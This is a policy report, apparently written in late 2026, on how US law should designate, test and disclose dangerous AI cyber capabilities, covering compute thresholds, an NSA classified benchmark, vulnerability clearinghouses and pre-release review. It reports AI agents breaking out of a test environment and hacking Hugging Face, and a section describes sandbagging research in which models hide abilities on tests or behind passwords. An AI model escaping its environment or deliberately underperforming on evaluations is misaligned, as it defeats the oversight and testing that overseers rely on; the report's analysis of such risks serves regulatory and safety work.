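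OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment this summer and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident was serious, but California officials said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### The compute line after Anthropic's December statement

Strong evidence against the compute line came on December 4, when Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes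 reinforcement learning and other later training. The bill's broad way of counting would therefore still not cover these models. Anthropic has an interest in how governments measure its products, but this disclosure undermines a rule that would exempt many of them.

Outsiders can only guess which models fall above or below the line. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov suggested that several Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, were below it and that Mythos and Fable were above it. If he is right, the line would have worked fairly well in April, because it would have separated Mythos Preview from the much weaker Opus 4.6.

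It would work less well from now on. Nesov roughly estimates that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that training has since become three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now build an equally strong model with about 10^26 operations. After one more modest efficiency gain, the bill would miss new models with the abilities that started the debate.

A company's larger models would not bring its models below the computing limit under the bill. If Anthropic has trained one model above the limit, it is a frontier developer, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. A company whose models are all below the limit would have no duties under the bill, however large its revenue. The bill also does not mention the computing used to train a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one. The smaller model could gain hacking skill this way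 while staying well under the limit.

Commerce could not correct this by regulation because it may only raise the threshold, a limit that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out. The review required at least every two years covers only whether to raise it. Yet under the bill, a new under secretary for AI security must take account of advances in algorithms and hardware, which are a reason to lower the threshold. Commerce could also define what counts as a substantial modification, but only for models already above the threshold.

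Congress could fix the mismatch by letting the under secretary lower the threshold too. A later administration might use that power to burden small firms, so the bill would need a floor. Anthropic's June proposal starts at 10^25 operations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A lower threshold would cover more harmless models, but that matters little if crossing it only requires a company to run a test.

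OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and other later training. Pachocki meant it for limits that laboratories would adopt themselves, but a regulator could use it too. In Kaplan's figures, however, loss does not closely track capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the test configurations differed. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with other evidence, including how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

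Compute is therefore more useful for deciding who must submit to testing than which models to designate. Even deciding who must be tested is difficult while the evidence is changing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave people exposed.

### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

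Section 3(a) of the order addresses measured cyber capability, not compute. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmarking process. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy), the president's science adviser, and Commerce (through the head of its standards institute).

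The NSA's director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department as appropriate. This second list omits Commerce, even though it houses CAISI, and the Treasury, which helps build the test and looks after bank security.

The Federal Register text leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether a particular model meets it. The words "such a determination" follow a phrase about setting the threshold. Section 3(b) lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an official. Commentators generally read the order as giving the director the final say on individual models as well. A statute should assign the two decisions separately.

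The order does not explain why the NSA was chosen. The most likely reason is its expertise, since the agency breaks codes and collects foreign intelligence by hacking computers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to mount test attacks with the strongest models. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

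VandeHei also reports, without naming the models or the legal basis, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If the report is right, officials already have something close to a veto under a nominally voluntary scheme, and other developers cannot see the standard those officials apply.

### Secrecy, and a separate assessor

A secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail them, and publishing the tasks may expose unpatched flaws that some of them rely on. Even announcing that the government has designated a model might help thieves choose which one to steal.

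In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts the point about adversaries but objects to how much is kept secret under the order. Developers without security clearance may not learn how their own models scored, and the people who defend critical infrastructure may not learn the scores either. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, no role. Small companies and academics cannot tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts can eventually examine the record. She adds that foreign governments are unlikely to trust an American intelligence agency to certify AI systems for their use.

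The argument for keeping the test tasks secret is strong, but the argument for withholding other details is much weaker. The NSA could publish the number of tasks, the estimated error rate, and how many models it tested and designated each year, in addition to the kind of ability it tests and the pass mark. None of this would show an adversary how to defeat the test.

An assessor can also be open about what it withholds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR still published its main conclusions, disclosed the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could not fully check the conclusions, but they could tell how far they had to rely on METR's judgment.

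The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for the classified test and decides whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These centres are non-profits that do long-term technical work for government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Under the proposal, cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the standards institute would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

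This is a practical improvement that seems to add little time or expense. However, the Defense Department sponsors several of these centres and also contains the NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but not fully independent of the NSA, whose work they would check. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors report disagreements directly to its intelligence committees.

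### Errors in measurement

Even an honestly run test with a clear threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose an authority designates any model that solves at least 60% of the tasks in a cyber test. Each model has a true success rate, which is the share it would solve given an endless supply of similar tasks. A real test has a limited number of tasks, so chance can push a model's score above or below that rate.

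A model with a true success rate of 55% falls below the 60% threshold and should not be designated. On a 50-task test, it solves 27.5 tasks on average, but the binomial formula gives it about a 29% chance of solving the 30 or more needed to reach the threshold. On a 200-task test, it solves 110 on average and has only about a 9% chance of solving the required 120 or more.

The opposite mistake is missing a dangerous model. If the true rate is 65%, the model scores below the threshold about 19% of the time with 50 tasks and about 6% with 200. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the typical error in the score, from about 7 percentage points to 3.5.

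Real tests are usually less reliable than this because their tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five, with each group based on a different program, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 tasks then provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. Long simulations are the least reliable because each run is expensive, so testers do fewer of them. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the 32-step network attack, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

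The authority can lower the pass mark to miss fewer dangerous models. With 200 tasks and a mark of 55%, it would miss the 65% model about 0.1% of the time, but it would designate the 55% model in more than half of tests. The right mark depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a dangerous model does ten times as much damage as wrongly designating a safe one, the authority should designate whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above one in eleven. This supports a low mark for duties that are easy to meet, such as telling CISA about a result, and a higher one for delaying a release.

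Repeated testing creates a loophole. If a developer could run three independent 50-task tests and submit only the lowest score, the 65% model would go undesignated about 46% of the time. The rules should require developers to register each test in advance and report every result.

### Abilities that a test can miss

Testing a model on more tasks reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct for under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what the model can do, perhaps because they use poor prompts or give it too little time. This matters enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, including for the hacking benchmark Cybench.

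Test results also depend on how much access testers have. A 2024 forum post about *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that Britain's AI institute seemed to have had only shallow access, and that users with more time might later bring out abilities it had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A designating authority's testers would need a version without safeguards. Testing that way in June would have given the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they share an underlying model. The authority could then have imposed lighter duties on Fable 5 because of its safeguards.

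The authority also has to decide how many attempts to allow the model in a test. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that counts only first attempts would understate that risk.

A model may also hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that they could prompt leading models of the time to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing well on general ones. They also trained models to hide an ability until a user supplied a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues reported in the same year that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations could often recover abilities hidden this way. Testers should therefore be able to fine-tune a model, and should investigate one that codes very well but fails easy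 hacking tasks. Neither check can rule out concealment by a more capable model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, sandbagging, such as deliberately failing an ordinary cyber test, might sometimes be a reportable incident. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

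Tests can also become too easy. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below some level. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show this. Testers could use problems that nobody has solved, but failing them may not show that a model is safe.

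After a model is released, a customer can connect it to a debugger, crash-finding software or a team of other AI agents, and the combination may cross a threshold that the model alone did not. The FRONTIER Act covers some changes by the developer, such as adding a feature or offering fine-tuning, if they call for a new risk assessment. It does not require the developer to retest whenever a customer builds something new with the model. The authority could test models with the best publicly available tools and repeat the tests when those tools improve.

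Open weights make the timing more important. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and train the model further, and a later designation cannot recall the copies. The authority would have to test before publication and leave a wider margin for error. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, but again only for models above 10^26 operations. Foreign developers may ignore a U.S. designation, but it would still be useful if the authority used it to tell American banks and utilities to prepare.

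### Appeal, revision and withdrawal

Executive Order 14409 provides no appeal process, and under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The lack of an appeal does little harm while participation is optional, but a binding designation would need a way to correct mistakes.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to offer a hearing on an emergency order, state the conditions for lifting it, and rescind it once the developer met them or the risk passed, according to Trahan's office. Congress could apply the same rules to designation and also let a developer with cleared staff or lawyers see the classified evidence.

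A natural first step in an appeal is a second test with new tasks and a different assessor. The authority should then pool the scores from both tests. In the invented 200-task example, this would give it about a 2% chance of wrongly designating the 55% model and a 7% chance of missing the 65% model. If passing the second test alone cancelled a designation, the chance of wrongly designating the 55% model would be less than 1%, but the chance of missing the 65% model would rise from 6% to about 12%. Duties to share information could continue during the appeal, because a short period of unnecessary reporting does much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

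The authority will also need to revise the list of capabilities. The debate began with software flaws, but by December officials were worried about encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause. A category limited to "finding and exploiting software flaws" might not cover that work. Congress could let the authority immediately add a related capability for a few months, and require public comment before the addition becomes permanent.

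The FRONTIER Act's timetable is too slow. A review every two years, followed by a wait of at least 180 days, could leave a threshold in place for two and a half years. An annual review would be better, with an extra one whenever a new model clearly beats the best earlier score.

Withdrawing a designation is harder because a capability can become common and still be dangerous. If several freely available models can write the same exploits, delaying another company's model protects almost nobody. But banks face more attackers once the capability is widely available, so their duty to prepare should not end when such delays do. In June Anthropic argued that weaker models could reproduce the exploit behind the government's order, and a good withdrawal procedure would have had an independent assessor check that claim.

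The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether a capability still counts once free, downloadable models have it. One part of its definition covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which suggests that the capability might no longer count. Another part excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that it would still count.

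A clearer statute could make each designation expire after perhaps six months, close to the estimated four to seven months by which open and foreign models trail the U.S. frontier. To renew it, the authority would have to show that the capability was still scarce and that restricting it still gave defenders useful time. Without renewal, the restrictions on release would lapse, but the duties on exposed sectors would continue until their supervisors found that the defences had caught up.

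## The duty to disclose capabilities and vulnerabilities

Once an authority has designated a capability, someone has to decide who is told about it first. Disclosure can cover three things here, each with an example from 2026. The first is a flaw in someone else's software, as when Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw to that system's maintainers. The second is a capability of the developer's own model, as when Anthropic told officials and then the public that Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws. The third is an incident, such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

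A patch fixes a vulnerability, but there is no comparable fix for a model's capability to find vulnerabilities, because the model can move on to the next program. Defenders therefore need different information about capabilities than about vulnerabilities, and they need it at different times.

| What someone discloses | Who reports | To whom | When | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
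| A flaw in software | Whoever finds it | The software's maintainer, or a coordinator if several companies share the flaw | Privately at once; publicly after about 90 days | Confirms it, writes a patch, warns users |
| A dangerous ability in a model | The developer or an outside tester | By choice, the federal government | Ideally before release | Nothing fixed in law; under a 2024 proposal, checks the evidence and alerts defenders |
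| An incident | The developer | State officials now; federal officials under the FRONTIER Act | Within 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January and under the bill | Reviews the report and may pass it on |

California's SB 53 comes closest to a duty to report capabilities. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

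### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

For ordinary software flaws, custom does most of the work that a law might do. The usual sequence is:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw and sends the maintainer a private report.
2. The maintainer checks that the flaw is real. If the maintainer does not answer, or the same code sits in many companies' products, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as CISA.
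3. The coordinator looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, opens a case and puts the two sides in touch.
4. Analysts score the severity and give the flaw a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same problem.
5. The maintainer writes a patch and releases it, usually with a public advisory.
6. The finder publishes the technical details.
7. The owners of affected machines install the patch.

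*Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a presentation from the Open Charge Alliance, an electric-car charging group, describes the middle steps of CISA's process for handling vulnerability disclosures. Analysts collect information about flaws from direct reports, public sources and the agency's own research. They ask the vendor to validate the researcher's claim, and a laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.

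The finder's deadline is a compromise. Without one, a vendor could leave a flaw unfixed for years, but publishing too early would show attackers how to exploit it. By convention, finders publish after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, according to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing. The 45 days give users time to install the patch.

That timetable worked better before attackers had AI. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, and they can now use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the security firm Mandiant said in March that exploits were arriving an average of seven days before patches. Shorter deadlines would help only if maintainers could meet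 them.

### A similar process for dangerous abilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted this process to capabilities that have both harmful and defensive uses. They interviewed 66 people from government, industry, academia and civil society. They aimed to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes public knowledge.

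Anyone who finds a dangerous capability or a vulnerability would send evidence to the developer and to a coordinator. The finder might be the developer's own tester, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. Preferably, the coordinator would be inside government and finders would have legal protection when they report. The coordinator would sort the reports and assign the important ones to an agency for follow-up. For serious cases, it would convene a working group of defenders under a lead agency. The defenders could include infrastructure agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers or, for a biological danger, firms that make DNA to order.

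Officials could order tests of similar models to learn whether the ability was widespread, or use the model to find and fix weak points in infrastructure. The developer could restrict access or guard the weights more closely. The plan works only if attackers do not yet know about the ability or cannot get a model that has it. Anthropic gave up secrecy with its April announcement, so Project Glasswing depended entirely on restricted access. A developer that published its weights would give up both secrecy and restricted access.

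One of the paper's hypothetical scenarios resembles what happened two years later. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model has become much better at hacking infrastructure. It tells the federal coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council, and federal agencies then work with the company to patch flaws across several sectors. A year later, an adversary builds an equally strong model but achieves little with it. In the real case, there was no federal coordinator, and Anthropic chose the defenders itself.

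If definitions are vague, a company that fears punishment for silence may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. A company may also send nothing if it is unsure whether legal protection covers a borderline report. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted a common reporting form and a shared method of ranking urgency. A designation statute could supply much of this, because developers could use a published threshold to decide which results to report.

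The paper identified four gaps in U.S. arrangements, and none has fully closed:

- **Evaluation.** In 2024 there was no robust system of tests and little agreement on which abilities were dangerous. Britain's simulated attacks and the NSA's secret benchmark have narrowed this gap for hacking.
- **Reporting.** Companies feared leaks of trade secrets, employees had no specific whistleblower protection, and government had no clear place to receive voluntary reports. SB 53 now protects some whistleblowers, and Executive Order 14409 gives developers a voluntary channel for asking whether a model crosses the cyber threshold.
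- **Coordination.** The reporting system under Biden's order limited how the rest of government could use the test results that Commerce received. That system has gone, so this gap has widened.
- **Defence.** No agency clearly owned some risks, especially a model that deceives its operators or acts on its own. Several agencies now share the work on cyber risks, but the order does not assign those other dangers to anyone.

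### Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 created a coordinator for software flaws. Under the Federal Register text, the coordinator is to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, discover and validate flaws, and decide which patches are most urgent and help distribute them. The Treasury leads this work in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

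The order set a deadline of July 2, and the administration launched the clearinghouse on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws from across industries. Reports go through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT Coordination Center has long handled vulnerability reports. Gold Eagle focuses on open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the administration did not name the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part.

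In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a law firm's note from the same month, said the software was not yet available for public use. Other researchers could keep using VINCE as usual. The launch announcement gave no count of flaws received or patched, and the government does not appear to have published one by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gold Eagle has made software safer.

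Funding is an obvious weakness, because the order relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months.

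Some critics would rather the government had not built its clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the private sector already does the job well and that Congress gave the government's part of it to CISA. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with its subsidiary Red Hat have each launched their own coordination projects. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) favours decentralised disclosure under shared norms, with Project Glasswing as its model, and warns that a state clearinghouse could let officials see into companies' proprietary systems.

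The critics are right that most finders will still write to the maintainer first, and that a government cannot stop researchers around the world from scanning the same code. But the government knows things that a private project does not, such as which industries foreign hackers are preparing to attack. This information could help a maintainer with 50 reports decide which one to fix first. Moussouris herself sees value in a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach maintainers and tells everyone affected about the fix.

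### Glasswing's figures and the shortage of people to fix flaws

The best numbers on this problem come from Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The Openwall security mailing list (2026) preserved the dashboard figures for May 22. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, re-examined the figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), when the project was almost five months old.

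| Stage | May 22 | Almost five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |
| Patched, in Anthropic's itemised ledger | | 202 |

Roughly nine in ten of the findings had not reached a maintainer by the later date. Anthropic had reported about 950 more since May, or some 270 a month. At that rate, it would need about seven years to report the rest, even if its models found nothing else. This estimate is crude, because many findings are minor and some are false, but it shows that a backlog forms before findings reach maintainers.

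The speed of disclosure and patching depends on how quickly people can do the work. Before telling a maintainer about a flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside firms normally reproduces it, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. Serious flaws then took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By May 22 the company had reported 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had patches, and another 827 confirmed ones had yet to be reported. The number of patches was low partly because most of the 90-day deadlines were still weeks away.

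The delay also has drawbacks. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. He also could not reconcile the dashboard's 421 patches with the ledger's 202. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the mismatch against Anthropic's published records.

Models can also add to the workload by overrating the severity of flaws. In April, Anthropic's hired reviewers had mostly agreed with the model's ratings, but later assessments showed less agreement. Of 1,752 findings that the model rated serious and humans had assessed by May, 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were serious. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. A law that made developers report every flaw their model rated serious would make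 urgent reports harder to find among the less serious ones.

Companies fix their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Other businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff who could change the code without waiting for anyone else.

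For open-source software, then, the bottleneck is checking and fixing reported vulnerabilities. A disclosure duty would lengthen the backlog unless somebody also paid for analysts and maintainers. Congress could require a developer that runs large scans to check its findings before sending them and to include a proposed patch with each report. That would shift some of the work to the company that creates it, though a maintainer would still have to review the patch.

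### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California's 15-day deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Outside AI, a 2021 rule gives banks 36 hours to report serious computer incidents, and a 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets a 72-hour deadline, the same as New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act.

A shorter deadline gets a warning out sooner but leaves less time to establish what happened. Regulators can ease this trade-off by asking for a brief notice first and a full report later. Fifteen days is too long when an attack is still spreading, because other potential victims could lose their systems in that time.

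The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. California officials considered the Hugging Face hack to be below SB 53's threshold, so no deadline applied. Incident reports also come too late for the main purpose of designation, which is to warn defenders before anyone misuses a capability. A designation statute would need a separate deadline that starts when a developer confirms a test result above the capability threshold. Three days seems reasonable for a short confidential notice, since the developer already has the result.

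The FRONTIER Act requires public reports, which attackers could read as soon as defenders could, so publication is a poor way to give defenders their first warning.

### Protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims

A company that discloses a flaw may worry that customers will sue or that its regulator will investigate. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warns that Gold Eagle could expose banks to both. Companies that share information with rivals may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

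The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these fears. It does not require companies to share information about cyber threats and defences, but it protects them from lawsuits when they share it with the government or one another under its rules. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, keeps the shared information confidential and limits how regulators can use it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

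The act's definition of a cyber threat indicator includes information that describes a security vulnerability, so it probably covers reports of software flaws. A court might decide that it does not cover a report that a new model can write exploits, because such a report describes a tool rather than a particular flaw or attack. In 2024, AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they were unsure whether antitrust law let them share test results. Congress could settle the matter by expressly protecting capability reports in the designation statute.

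The act's other problem is that it keeps expiring. It first expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time, with several lapses. In September 2026 a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11 (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On December 8 the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government through March 19 and extend the act again, while negotiations continued in the Senate (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*, 2026).

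The administration wants to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for ten years. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend its protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the outgoing chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

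If the 2015 information-sharing act lapsed, VINCE would keep running, but company lawyers would be more cautious about what goes into it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that private exchanges of threat information may collapse without the act's authorisations. A mandatory duty would reduce this danger for the reports it covers, since companies would have to send them anyway. Most flaw reports would remain voluntary, however, so Gold Eagle needs protections that last longer than a budget cycle.

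### Theft and government use of unpatched flaws

A database of unpatched flaws would be very useful to a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris called it "a juicy target", because one successful break-in could replace more than a thousand separate ones. The objection became stronger in late November, when an intruder got into part of the systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, adds that the CIA and FBI had also been breached recently.

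The Treasury breach weakens any assurance that government systems are safe because they are important, though it is not evidence that anyone has broken into VINCE, which is at Carnegie Mellon. A better response to the risk of theft is to store less. Under Little's law, a queueing rule, the average number of items in a store equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 600 unpatched flaws arrived each month, a thief would find about 1,800 if they stayed for three months, but fewer than 300 if they stayed for two weeks. Faster patching therefore reduces what a thief could steal, as well as protecting the software. Gold Eagle could also leave exploit code with the finder and keep only what it needs to contact the maintainer and rank the report.

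The other objection is that the government may prefer using a flaw to fixing it. The NSA takes part in the clearinghouse and also hacks foreign systems. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years, along with an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Hackers stole the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but in May the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread through unpatched machines around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

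The government mainly uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws that federal agencies discover. Under a charter published in 2017, an agency that finds a new, non-public flaw submits it to a board drawn from intelligence, law enforcement, defence and civilian departments. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or investigations against how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and the board must reconsider each year any flaw it keeps secret.

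This is a real but limited check. The NSA runs the board's secretariat, and some agreements with foreign governments and private companies can keep a flaw out of the normal process. A president can also rewrite the charter, because it is executive policy. The board debates flaws one at a time, so it could not keep up if the NSA began searching with models as strong as Mythos Preview. The government said that the process led it to disclose 39 flaws in 2023, whereas Mythos Preview produced thousands of candidate flaws in weeks.

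Flaws that outsiders report raise a different issue. The finders want them fixed, and many would stop sending reports if they suspected that the NSA could use them first. CISA dealt with this in a 2020 directive on flaws in federal agencies' own systems by promising not to submit the reports it receives to the equities process. Congress could write the same promise into law for Gold Eagle, require the clearinghouse to notify the maintainer within a few days of confirming a flaw, and bar the NSA from using any report for an attack before a patch is out. The NSA could still look for flaws itself, but it would gain nothing from delaying fixes for reported ones.

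## Review before release and orders to stop a model

A warning does little to help defenders if the model goes on sale the next day. Between the end of training and public release, a developer usually tests the model, lets its own staff use it, and sometimes shares it with chosen partners. The federal schemes intervene at different points.

| Stage | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act |
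|---|---|---|---|
| Last weeks of training | Tests, if the developer offers the model | Developer may ask whether the model crosses the secret cyber threshold | Licensed assessor monitors the very largest developers |
| Use inside the company | No fixed role | No fixed role | Large developers summarise the risks every three months |
| Early access for partners | No fixed role | Up to 30 days of government access first | Report on the model, which may go to Commerce alone |
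| Public release | No power to delay it | No further step | Public report, due by release day |
| After release | More tests by agreement | No further step | Incident reports, and a new report after a substantial modification |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order at any of these stages.

### CAISI's voluntary tests

CAISI can test a model as soon as its developer hands over a working version. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to join.

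By May 5 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings and after release.

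This is good access, but the developer decides whether to grant it, and CAISI cannot delay a release after a bad result. CAISI's capacity is also limited. If the evaluations began with the 2024 agreements, it has averaged about two a month. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic safety assessments.

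CAISI may also be losing some of its independence. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The 30-day window and the unpublished framework

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 adds a timetable for models with strong hacking capabilities. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft, including by insiders.

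The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not set a minimum period for the partners' work. It also does not require officials to report what they find or explain what happens if they find something alarming.

Those details may be in the framework that agencies had to design by August 1. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10.

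The White House does not appear to have fully explained the reason for the secrecy in public. The most likely reason is that the framework relies on the classified cyber benchmark. But the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, so officials could publish the deadlines, access rules and criteria for choosing partners without revealing any test questions.

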